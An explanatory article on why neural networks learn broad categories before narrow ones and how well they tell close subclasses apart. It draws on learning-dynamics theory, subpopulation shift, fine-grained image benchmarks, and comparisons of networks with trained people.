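# Fine-Grained and Coarse Generalisation in Neural Networks, and Whether the Gap Limits Progress Toward General Intelligence

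## What do fine-grained and coarse generalisation mean?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, through a training procedure that adjusts its many internal numbers until its outputs match the answers people want. People have long used neural networks for classification, which means sorting inputs such as photographs into categories. Some categories contain narrower ones, as animals include dogs and dogs include Dalmatians, so a network can get the broad category right and the narrow one wrong. Networks also tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animal or vehicle, sooner and from less data than narrow ones, such as one warbler species or another. The word "generalisation" covers two abilities here that need separate names.

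Suppose someone trains a network on photographs of poodles, terriers, Persian cats and Siamese cats. Each breed is a subclass, a narrow category within a broader superclass, here dog or cat. Asking the network to tell poodles from terriers in new photographs tests fine-grained generalisation, the ability to distinguish close subclasses on new examples. Asking it whether a Dalmatian, which was not in the training photographs, is a dog or a cat tests coarse generalisation, the ability to assign new examples to the right superclass, even when their subclass was absent from training. The three dog breeds come from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), a set of tests of this second ability on unseen subclasses.

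A new photograph of a poodle also tests coarse generalisation if the question is only "dog or cat?", but it is a much easier test than a photograph of a Dalmatian. What an experiment shows about coarse generalisation therefore depends heavily on which kind of photograph it used.

### Training, representations and probes

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each category. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A loss function then measures how far the output is from the label a person gave the photograph. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training works out which small change to each of the classifier's internal numbers would lower the loss,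 makes those changes, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs.

In the simplest sense, a network generalises when it succeeds on examples it was not trained on. Researchers measure this by holding some photographs back from training and testing the network's accuracy on them. Low loss on the training photographs is weak evidence of generalisation, because a large network can memorise them.

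Label granularity means how narrow the categories are that the training labels name. The same photograph can carry the label "terrier" or the label "dog", and the choice changes what the loss rewards. Say the network receives a photograph of a terrier and puts out 0.4 for poodle, 0.4 for terrier and 0.1 for each cat breed. Adding up the dog breeds gives 0.8 for dog. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows that the loss on narrow labels splits exactly into a broad part and a within-class part:

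−log p(terrier) = −log p(dog) − log p(terrier, given dog)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.916 = 0.223 + 0.693, and most of it comes from confusion between breeds. If the label had been "dog", the loss would be only 0.223, however the network divided the 0.8 between poodle and terrier. A broad label therefore gives every subclass under it the same push during training, as *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) derives, and the loss itself does nothing to separate them.

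Between the pixels and the final scores, the network computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. This vector of activations is the network's representation of the photograph. Representations are useful in their own right. *Images of the unseen* describes an eight-layer network, trained only to predict image labels, whose representations also give measures of visual similarity that closely match human intuitions.

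A linear probe tests what information a representation holds. The researcher freezes the network, so that its parameters no longer change, and trains a classifier that can only take weighted sums of the values in the representation. If the probe separates poodles from terriers in a network trained with both labelled "dog", the representation held breed information that the network's outputs could not express. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that weighted sums cannot pick out.

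### Why the two abilities can pull against each other

If the network relies on coat texture, it separates poodles from terriers almost perfectly, because poodles have tight curls and terriers have wiry hair. But it has not learned what dogs have in common. A Dalmatian's short, smooth coat looks most like a Siamese cat's among the training photographs, so the network may well call the Dalmatian a cat. If the network relies on muzzle length instead, it groups the Dalmatian with the dogs but confuses poodles with terriers, because both breeds have long muzzles. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence about the score on the other, and fixing one defect may not fix the other.

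How often features conflict in this way is an empirical question. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* points out that narrow categories are mostly refinements of broad ones. Most breeds are visually recognisable as dogs, for example, so a representation that serves one level should partly serve the other. Penguins and ostriches are exceptions because they look unlike most birds.

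In *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"*, Chang, Pang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict both the order and the family of a bird (an order contains several families) and varied how much each task counted in the loss. Giving families more weight made the network better at predicting orders, but giving orders more weight made it worse at predicting families. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also found that training on narrow labels helps with broad categories, and suggested that narrow labels make the network learn more features than broad labels alone require. The benefit shrank as the number of broad categories rose from 5 to 20, and was negligible beyond 15.

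These experiments don't show that narrow labels are better in general, because they tested networks on new photographs of kinds already in the training data, which is the poodle version of the coarse test. Broad labels also seem to have benefits. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* criticises the usual labels for splitting dogs into breeds without ever grouping them as dogs, whereas children commonly hear both kinds of name. *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021) found that training with the broader names produced representations closer to people's.

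### Where the categories come from

Most of this research borrows its hierarchy from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs widely used to train image classifiers, takes its categories from WordNet. Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021) observe in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift* that standard classifiers ignore this hierarchy and treat all classes as unrelated. Mistaking a husky for a beagle therefore counts as just as serious an error as mistaking it for a bullfrog. They propose grading errors by the number of steps in the hierarchy between the correct class and the predicted one.

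WordNet's tree organises words by meaning rather than objects by appearance, which is why umbrellas and roofs are grouped together as "coverings". Its branch for dogs is 25 times the size of its branch for cats, so depth in the tree is a poor guide to how narrow a category is. Santurkar and colleagues had to rearrange the tree by hand, grouping objects by appearance and putting categories of similar breadth at the same depth. "Fine" and "coarse" are always relative to a hierarchy that someone designed.

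Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that people give special status to one middle level of categories, which they called basic. It is the broadest level at which the members of a category still have many attributes in common. They asked 200 students to list attributes of objects at three levels, and judges then corrected the lists. The students listed three attributes common to all furniture, but the judges removed all three. On the corrected lists, tables, lamps and chairs averaged 7.0 attributes each, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs averaged 7.8. Nearly all the shared attributes therefore appear at the step from furniture to chair. The next step down adds very few, because a kitchen chair shares most of its attributes with other chairs. This overlap also helps explain why close subclasses are hard to tell apart.

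Students strongly preferred basic-level names when naming pictures, using them in about 530 of 540 answers in each of three conditions, even where only a narrower name would have told the pictures apart. Follow-up tests showed that the students mostly knew the other names. Rosch and colleagues had expected maple, trout and sparrow to be basic categories, but for their city-dwelling students the basic categories were tree, fish and bird.

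One subject, a former airplane mechanic, could list far more attributes of airplanes than anyone else, which hinted that the level depends on what a person knows. Tanaka and Taylor followed this up with dog and bird experts in *Object Categories and Expertise* (1991). Bird experts named birds by species on 74% of trials, and dog experts named dogs by breed on 40%. Outside their own field, the two groups together used such narrow names on only 21% of trials.

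Later work casts doubt on the idea that people recognise the basic level first. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009) flashed photographs for 26 milliseconds and had people release a button when they saw a target. People took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to decide "dog" or "bird" than to decide "animal". The delay disappeared when the other photographs contained no animals, which suggests that people spent the extra time ruling out similar animals. *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* also found that people were fastest at the broadest level, so people may name things at the basic level even though they recognise a broader category first.

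When a network answers "dog" to a picture of a Dalmatian, it may reflect a habit of naming rather than a failure to tell breeds apart. Vision-language models, which join a language model to an image-processing network to answer questions about pictures, seem to have a similar habit. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, asked two small open models to describe 28,250 images in minimal words. The basic-level name appeared in 60% of one model's answers and 52% of the other's. These figures fell slightly, to 54% and 49%, when the prompt told the models to answer as experts. The method counts any answer without the expected word as a choice of another level, although some must have been mistakes. People also differ over how specific a label they want. When Chang and colleagues had 50 people choose labels for bird photographs, they picked the species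 36.4% of the time, the family 30.4% and the order 29.2%.

### Two forms of subpopulation shift

The Dalmatian test is an example of subpopulation shift, where the classes to be predicted stay the same but their subclasses, or how often those subclasses occur, differ between training and test. Researchers call the distribution of the training data the source distribution and that of the test data the target distribution.

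In one form, the target contains subclasses that the source lacks entirely. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must sort vehicles into small and large. Its training photographs of small vehicles show golf carts and race cars, and then it meets coupes and sedans. In the other form every subclass appears in training, but the proportions change. Both fit one formula, in which the photographs of dogs are a mixture of breeds:

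p(photograph, given dog) = sum over breeds of p(breed, given dog) × p(photograph, given breed)

Changing the proportions of breeds changes the weights, p(breed | dog). In the extreme case, a breed is absent from training, so its weight is zero in training and above zero in the test.

A network's accuracy can fall when the proportions of familiar breeds change, even if no new breed appears. Suppose a network correctly calls 99% of poodles dogs but only 60% of terriers. If 95% of the dogs are poodles and the rest are terriers, its accuracy on dogs is about 97%. If the proportions are reversed, the same network's accuracy falls to about 62%. Measuring accuracy on terriers separately in the source data would have revealed the weakness, and giving terriers more weight in training might fix it. Neither is possible for Dalmatians, because the source data contains none, so the network has to rely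 on what it learned about dogs from other breeds.

### What "general intelligence" means here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can. This is close to the definition from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition and rejects it, arguing that human abilities are not truly general and that the definition leaves out physical tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a more specific standard: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, across ten abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. Their image recognition test covers commonplace objects, and they deliberately leave out the pooled expertise of all specialists, so a system could meet their standard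 and still be very bad at telling warbler species apart.

The choice of definition matters more now that prominent people say AGI has arrived. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both said so in September 2026, after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. The same month, Musser reported wide disagreement among researchers in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that the first large language models were already general, while Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet.

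The disputed claim is that networks' relative weakness at narrow distinctions is a fundamental obstacle to AGI that more data and larger models will not remove. Opponents argue that better data, finer labels or greater scale closes the gap, or that AGI does not require closing it.

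## Why do networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones?

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why networks learn broad distinctions first, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network takes an item, such as a canary, as input and predicts its properties, such as that it can move and can fly. The paper's equations give the time at which the network learns each distinction, so researchers can check whether it learns a narrow distinction late or not at all.

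### The equations

A vector x identifies the item. The network multiplies x by two matrices of adjustable weights, W₁ and then W₂, to predict the item's properties, ŷ = W₂W₁x. This is a deep linear network, meaning it has more than one layer but none of the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply between layers. A single matrix could make the same predictions, so the extra layer changes only how the network learns.

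After each example, training adjusts both matrices a little to reduce the squared error. If the adjustments are small enough, only averages over the whole data set matter. The important one is the input-output correlation matrix C, the average of yxᵀ, where y is the item's true list of properties. It records which properties go with which items. Saxe and colleagues also assume that the inputs for different items are unrelated and scaled so that the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix. The weights then change at these rates:

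τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here t is training time, and τ is a constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows.

Each equation contains both matrices, so neither is easy to solve alone. A singular value decomposition gets around this by splitting C into a sum of separate patterns, or modes:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each mode pairs a division of the items (v) with the properties that go with it (u). In one mode, v is positive for animals and negative for plants, while u is positive for moving and negative for having roots. The singular value s measures how strongly the division and the properties are associated in the data.

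If the weights start out small, and about equally strong in both layers, each mode grows almost independently of the others. Let a be the strength of a mode in the network's own predictions. Then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor a is there because the correction to each layer passes through the other layer, so a weak mode gets only weak corrections. Growth stops when a reaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts from a small strength a₀:

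a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

At first the mode grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so a mode with twice the singular value grows at twice the rate. The time it takes to get from a small strength ε to within ε of its final value is approximately

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

In a network with a single layer, the corresponding time is τ ln(s/ε). Because this time isn't divided by s, all modes finish at about the same time. The order therefore depends on both the data and the network having more than one layer.

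### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, which have seven properties among them. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

If all four are equally common, the singular values follow from counting shared properties. The canary has three properties, of which it shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. To find s for a distinction, add up the canary's overlap with its own side (including itself), subtract its overlap with the other side, divide by four and take the square root. The tree-flower distinction works the same way, starting from the oak. With ε = 0.01, the results are:

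| What the mode captures | Overlap | s | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | √7/2 ≈ 1.32 | 3.7τ |
| Animal or plant | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | √3/2 ≈ 0.87 | 5.2τ |
| Bird or fish | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1/2 | 7.8τ |
| Tree or flower | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1/2 | 7.8τ |

The animal-plant distinction has a larger singular value because all four items provide evidence for it, while only the canary and the salmon provide evidence for the distinction between birds and fish.

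The network's score for "salmon can fly" should be zero, but during training it rises to about 0.26 at 3.1τ before falling back. This happens because the network begins to associate flying with animals before it can properly separate the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones.

The same model shows how learning narrow distinctions affects how the network generalises new facts. Suppose someone teaches it a new property of the canary by adjusting only the weights that lead to that property. If the network has learned only what all four items have in common, it extends the property to all of them at full strength. Once it has learned to tell animals from plants, it still extends the property fully to the salmon, but only at strength 0.21 to the oak. After it has learned everything, the strengths fall to 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14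 for the oak, so the network still generalises more to the salmon than to the oak, but less to both than before.

### Rare categories and deep hierarchies

Suppose canaries and salmon each fall from 25% to 5% of the examples, while oaks and roses rise to 45% each. The network learns the bird-fish distinction only from canaries and salmon. It now sees them a fifth as often, so learning the distinction takes five times as long, about 39τ. The network separates oaks from roses in about 4.3τ, well before it learns that canaries and salmon move. It can therefore learn a narrow distinction within a common category before a broad fact about a rare one. Networks usually learn broad distinctions first because more examples usually teach them.

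Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* for a simplified classification problem where each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. There, the singular value linking a class to its label is proportional to how common the class is.

Large hierarchies make the delay much longer. For a family tree with many branches at every level, Saxe and colleagues find that the time to learn a level is proportional to √(M/Δ), where M is the number of categories at that level and Δ is how much more similar items are when they share one of those categories. If every category splits into ten and Δ stays the same, each level takes about three times as long to learn as the one above it.

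Networks don't always learn the broadest distinction first. If birds and fish have opposite properties, rather than merely different ones, the overlap between them is negative. Subtracting this negative overlap raises the singular value for bird versus fish, while the singular value for the broader animal category falls. Saxe and colleagues suggest this could explain why people sometimes first learn the middle-level categories that Rosch and colleagues called basic.

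### Ordinary networks and language models

The four-item network is linear, and the theory assumes squared error and a network that starts with no knowledge. But the same order appears in networks that break some of these assumptions. Saxe and colleagues set out to explain an older simulation in which a nonlinear network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

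Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended the theory to networks that predict the next word. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on sentences that give an attribute and then name an organism that has it. The network had separated animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Finer concepts, such as living in water, emerged between epochs 40 and 200. In another test, with two common and two rare classes, the network began to separate the common ones at step 13, began to recognise the rare ones around step 30 and cleared up the remaining confusion by step 55. Their proof covers only squared error, but language models normally train with cross-entropy, where the modes affect one another and the mathematics is much harder.

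Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*. They invented a language whose words fall into broad categories, which split into middle-sized and then narrow ones. Each level has its own rules about which words can follow which. A tiny transformer learned the broad categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by 69,000 and the narrow ones by 134,000. The order was the same when they averaged over 100 networks with different random starting weights, and in six versions of the language with different word orders. At step 15,000, one network mixed up the narrow categories within the correct broad category, but it ranked all 40 words of that broad category above every other word, even though it had never been trained on most of the combinations it was predicting.

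The effect is less pronounced in models trained on real text. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, examined copies of GPT-2 small, an early language model, saved throughout its training. They compared verbs of giving, where "to" introduces a recipient, with verbs of motion, where "to" introduces a place. The model's predictions began to differ between the two classes 50 steps before they began to differ between verbs of the same class. In a second pair of verb classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Fifty steps is a tiny part of a 400,000-step run, but the difference between giving and motion verbs peaked around step 3,000, while verbs within each class continued to diverge until the end of training.

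Jian and Manning also checked whether the text alone could produce this order. They counted which words occurred near each verb in larger and larger samples of the training text. In these counts, differences between individual verbs appeared before the classes did. The broad-first order therefore seems to come partly from how the model learns.

Networks can also lose broad structure later in training. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained transformers on an artificial language with semantic categories. Early in training, the similarities between the networks' representations closely matched those categories, but the match later weakened. A network that is still improving at its training task may therefore be losing some of the structure that would help it assign an unfamiliar subclass to the right broad category.

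Networks do not learn everything from large to small. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) studied models that generate images or text, and found that the image model got simple, low-level features right before more complex ones. That hierarchy is made of parts and wholes, however, which is different from a hierarchy of categories and subcategories, such as dogs and Dalmatians.

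### Simplicity and frequency biases

Several other lines of research have found that networks learn simple things first, but they define "simple" differently. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that image classifiers learn simple statistics first. The classifiers used averages and correlations between pairs of input values before they used patterns involving more values at once. Researchers call this distributional simplicity bias. Language models similarly learn how common individual words are and then which pairs occur together, and *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) found that they go on to learn interactions among more and more words. This bias would favour broad categories if animals and vehicles, for example, differ in their average appearance while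 two warbler species differ only in a particular combination of markings. That is plausible, but these experiments did not compare broad and narrow categories.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that networks learn low-frequency functions, which change slowly as their input changes, before high-frequency functions, which change quickly. This tendency is called spectral bias. Separating two nearly identical birds seems to need a high-frequency function, because the answer has to change when the picture barely does. But Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that ImageNet classifiers learned higher-frequency functions for classes with more internal variety. A broad class with very varied members may therefore need a high-frequency function too, so spectral bias doesn't always favour broad categories.

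"Frequency" can also mean how often something appears in the data. *Position* (2026) suggests that the real bias could be towards learning common patterns first, and that these patterns may happen to be statistically simple. The calculation with rare animals supports this, as does research on factual knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that language models acquire this knowledge after a long plateau shaped by how often different people and things appear in the text.

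### Does learning late mean never learning?

In the equations, every mode with a singular value above zero eventually reaches full strength, though a mode with a small s takes longer. The networks of Wang and colleagues also eventually learned all three levels of their language. But a narrow distinction can still remain unlearned in several ways.

Because networks learn broad distinctions first, people may stop training too soon. A network that has learned only the first two modes in the four-item example has removed five-sixths of its initial squared error, but it still cannot tell a canary from a salmon. Someone watching only the total error could conclude that training was nearly finished. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes the same problem with spectral bias, where high-frequency errors often remain after the loss has almost stopped falling.

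A network can also be too small to learn narrow distinctions. With only two units in its middle layer, the four-item network can represent only two modes. The best it can do is keep the two strongest, so it never separates the canary from the salmon, however long it trains.

Noise can hide a category as well. Saxe and colleagues consider a category whose members tend to have certain properties, buried in a large table of random ones. They define its coherence as

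signal-to-noise ratio × (items in the category × properties in the category) / √(all items × all properties)

If a category's coherence is 1 or less, the network does not learn it. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 of each, coherence is 0.71 and the network does not learn the category. But this limit on category size depends on the data set. Doubling the number of recorded properties, both those typical of the category and the rest, would raise the smaller category's coherence from 0.71 to just over 1.

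The training targets may also leave the distinction out. If the four-item network had to predict only growing, moving and roots, the canary and the salmon would have identical targets, so the singular value for bird versus fish would be zero and the learning time infinite. Similarly, if a simple feature gives the right answers in training, the network may not learn a better one. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which a bias toward simple features harmed generalisation. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network adopts a complex feature once there is enough data for its better predictions to outweigh its added complexity. In their partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the theory predicted.

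The order also depends on the training method. Ordinary gradient descent makes its biggest changes along the strongest modes, while Muon, a newer method for updating weights, makes roughly equal changes along all of them. For an idealised version of Muon, Vasudeva and colleagues prove that every mode of a linear network grows at the same rate until it reaches its final strength. Weaker modes have lower final strengths, so they finish sooner. In the four-item example, the network would finish learning the bird-fish distinction in about three-quarters of the time it takes to learn animal-plant. They also show that, in the simple one-layer case, gradient descent reaches the same final solution as Muon.

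The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a small test with plants and animals, gradient descent learned the broad categories first, while Muon learned broad and narrow ones more evenly. Muon also learned rare words in children's stories faster than either plain gradient descent or Adam, a widely used method. On other data sets with rare groups, Adam did about as well as Muon or better. These results suggest that the order of learning depends on the training method and isn't a fixed property of neural networks.

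The theory describes a network that starts with no knowledge. Saxe and colleagues warn that learning can go very differently in a network that already has substantial knowledge, as most networks do when people train them on a specialised task. The theory also does little to explain how many photographs a network needs before it can identify new ones, because it treats the canary as a single item rather than as thousands of different birds. The case for a permanent limit therefore needs another premise, such as that rare categories will always have too few examples, or that a network's representations cannot capture differences below a certain size.

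## How well do networks tell close categories apart when the labels name them?

When the labels name every warbler species, a network lowers its loss by separating them. Researchers call this task fine-grained classification. If networks could not learn fine distinctions, they would fail at this task even with such labels.

### Why close categories are hard

*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) describes telling close categories apart as picking out subtle features despite changes in pose, lighting and background. Two bird species may differ only in a stripe above the eye, yet two photographs of the same species can differ in almost every pixel if one bird is flying and the other is sitting in a bush. A network that sorts photographs by overall similarity will therefore tend to sort them by pose and background.

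Labelled examples are also scarce. The table gives the sizes of the main datasets. The size of iNaturalist comes from *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017), and the other sizes come from *CLIP-Guided Label-Free Discriminative Region Scoring for Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) and *Phase-Aware Spatial-Frequency Fusion for Few-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026).

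| Dataset | Categories | Photographs | Average per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 11,788 | 59 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 cars, usually by make, model and year | 16,185 | 83 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 aircraft variants | 10,000 | 100 |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 breeds | 20,580 | about 170 |
| iNaturalist (2017) | over 5,000 plant and animal species | 859,000 | about 170 |

The averages include photographs that researchers hold back for testing, so a network trains on fewer. In iNaturalist, the number of photographs also varies widely between species, because some are more common and easier to photograph than others.

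### From 67% to about 90%

Van Horn and colleagues found that the best single networks in 2017 named the right iNaturalist species on the first guess only 67% of the time. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network with seven billion parameters, trained on photographs without labels. A linear probe on its representations named the right species for 85.6% of photographs in the 2018 edition of iNaturalist and 89.8% in the 2021 edition. The editions differ, so the rise from 67% is not an exact measure of progress. Size alone doesn't explain the higher scores, because Web-DINO, which also has seven billion parameters and was trained without labels, reached only 74.1% on the 2021 edition.

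Scores on the CUB birds, where random guessing would get 0.5%, have risen more slowly. *H3Former* (2025) compares published methods. Those from 2020 and 2021 score between 88.4% and 89.1%, the best from 2022 scores 91.9%, and the paper's own method scores 92.7%.

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains how such errors got into ImageNet. The people who checked its labels saw one proposed label at a time and did not know the other categories. Even if they had known, non-experts could hardly have told its 24 terrier breeds apart. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller) estimates that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, are wrong. An earlier estimate, made with ornithologists, was at least 4% for ImageNet's birds. If CUB had a similar error rate,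 a perfect classifier would score about 96%, and a gain of one percentage point near the top would be hard to interpret.

Wrong labels explain only some of the errors, however. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewers went through the remaining mistakes of the best ImageNet classifiers and found that nearly half weren't mistakes, but about 40% were obviously wrong to a human.

### What raised the scores

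Early systems explicitly located an object's parts, so they could compare two birds' beaks whichever way the birds were facing. *QuIC* (2026) explains that this often required people to draw boxes or mark points on the training photographs, which was expensive. Later systems learn where to look from the species label alone.

H3Former is a recent example. It divides a photograph into patches and computes a vector for each one. It also computes 16 reference vectors, each standing for a possible region of the image, and measures how well every patch matches every region. If Qᵢ is the vector for patch i, Kₘ is the vector for region m, and d is the length of these vectors, the weight of the patch in the region is

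Aᵢₘ = exp(Qᵢ·Kₘ/√d) / sum over all regions r of exp(Qᵢ·Kᵣ/√d)

The network then adds up the patches in each region according to these weights. Patches that show similar things can end up in the same region even when they are far apart in the photograph, as a bird's two wings might be. Training adjusts the regions to reduce errors in naming species, without anyone specifying what they should be. Two other methods built on the same base network scored 91.0% and 91.6% on CUB, so the gain from this approach is small.

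Higher resolution preserves the details that separate species. H3Former processes photographs 448 pixels wide, twice the width that many classifiers use, so a stripe that would be two pixels wide at the smaller size is four pixels wide. The published comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from resolution, because the methods also differ in other ways.

Large-scale pretraining, or training a network on a big general collection before the specialised task, probably matters more. H3Former's base network had already learned from ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet, before it trained on any CUB photographs. This is partly why fifty-nine photographs per species are enough.

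After learning one set of categories, a network can often tell new ones apart from only a few labelled examples. *Phase-Aware Spatial-Frequency Fusion* reports results for tests with five new categories and one or five labelled photographs of each. With one photograph per category, an existing method called FRN was right 74.9% of the time on birds, 60.4% on dogs and 67.5% on cars. With five, it reached 89.4%, 79.3% and 88.0%. Guessing would score 20%. However, choosing among five categories is much easier than choosing among 200, and the five need not be closely related.

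### Models built for biology

*BioCLIP* (2023) took CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match images with text, and continued its training on more than 10 million pictures of living things. The text for each picture could include the organism's full classification, from kingdom down to species. One part of the network turns the picture into a vector and another does the same for the text. For each picture, the loss is

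−log [ exp(similarity to its own label/τ) / sum over labels of exp(similarity to each label/τ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. There is a matching term for each label. Two warblers in the same genus share every word of their classification except the last, so the text carries the information about related species that standard classifiers ignore.

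*BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) scaled this up to 214 million images and about 952,000 taxa (species and other biological groups). The table shows the percentage of test images that the models named correctly when given zero, one or five labelled examples per species from the test collection.

| Test | CLIP, no examples | BioCLIP 2, no examples | BioCLIP 2, one | BioCLIP 2, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
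| North American birds | 66.5 | 74.9 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Insects | 9.0 | 55.3 | 74.6 | 89.3 |
| A second insect set | 11.7 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 44.3 |
| Rare species | 35.2 | 76.8 | 59.5 | 77.2 |
| Camera traps | 29.5 | 53.9 | 48.1 | 67.7 |

Even with no examples, these are mainly tests on new photographs of species the model has already seen, because its training data covers 77% of the species that conservationists list as threatened. Giving the model one example can produce worse results than giving it none, probably because a single photograph may not represent the whole species well. The results on the second insect set also show that specialist training doesn't solve every narrow task.

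BioCLIP 2 also shows how a network can cope with large differences within a species. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier to name species from photographs of young animals and then tested it on adults, and the other way round. As the model's training data grew from 1 million to 214 million images, the classifier got better at recognising species across ages. It also got better at telling young animals from adults. These two improvements might seem to conflict, but the model represents age and species in increasingly separate directions. To measure this, Gu and colleagues computed

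ρ = ‖UᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

where the columns of D are differences within species, such as young versus adult, and U contains the directions that separate species. If ρ is zero, ageing does not move an animal's representation towards another species at all. They found that ρ fell as the training data grew.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* that general-purpose vision-language models still lag behind specialist models at naming narrow categories.

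### Networks compared with people

ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 118 dog breeds as well as hundreds of kinds of object, which makes it useful for comparing networks with people. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reports that untrained people found it extremely hard to choose the right category for a photograph, often because they didn't know that category was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two people who had practised. Each could give up to five answers per photograph and look at 13 examples of every category.

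One person practised on 500 photographs and then got 5.1% of 1,500 test photographs wrong. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 competition, got 6.8% of them wrong. The other person practised on only 100 photographs and got 12.0% of a smaller test set wrong, while GoogLeNet got 5.8% of that set wrong.

The first person beat GoogLeNet overall but did worse on close categories. Confusions between similar dogs, monkeys, snakes or birds caused 28 of this person's errors and only 7 of GoogLeNet's. Allowing five answers makes such distinctions easier for both. For example, ImageNet has only five kinds of turtle, so anyone who recognises a turtle can list them all.

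Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a stricter comparison, allowing one answer per photograph and accepting any that correctly described something in the picture. Five of the researchers practised for about two months, with drills on dogs, terriers, monkeys and insects that gave immediate feedback. During the test, they could consult their own 400-page guide to the categories and 100 example photographs per category. They took a median of 36 hours to label the 2,000 test photographs.

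On the half of the test photographs that came from ImageNet, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best network scored 95.5%. Leaving out the dogs raised the people's scores by an average of 1.9 points, but the network's by only about half a point. This implies that the people named roughly 75% to 86% of the dogs correctly, compared with about 92% for the network. Each dog percentage comes from only about 118 photographs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Mislabelled breeds are probably not the main explanation for the gap, because many of the dog labels came from descriptions written by the dogs' owners.

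The hardest photographs show the same pattern. All five people mislabelled the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. In a wider comparison, all 72 networks mislabelled the same 27 photographs, 19 of which had an object, such as a cup or a nail, as the main label.

The researchers were not dog experts, so the study does not show that networks can beat a dog-show judge. It does show that two months of serious practice left capable adults behind a 2020 network on dog breeds. Classifiers have improved since then, with the best reaching 97% or more on a similar ImageNet test in *When does dough become a bagel?*

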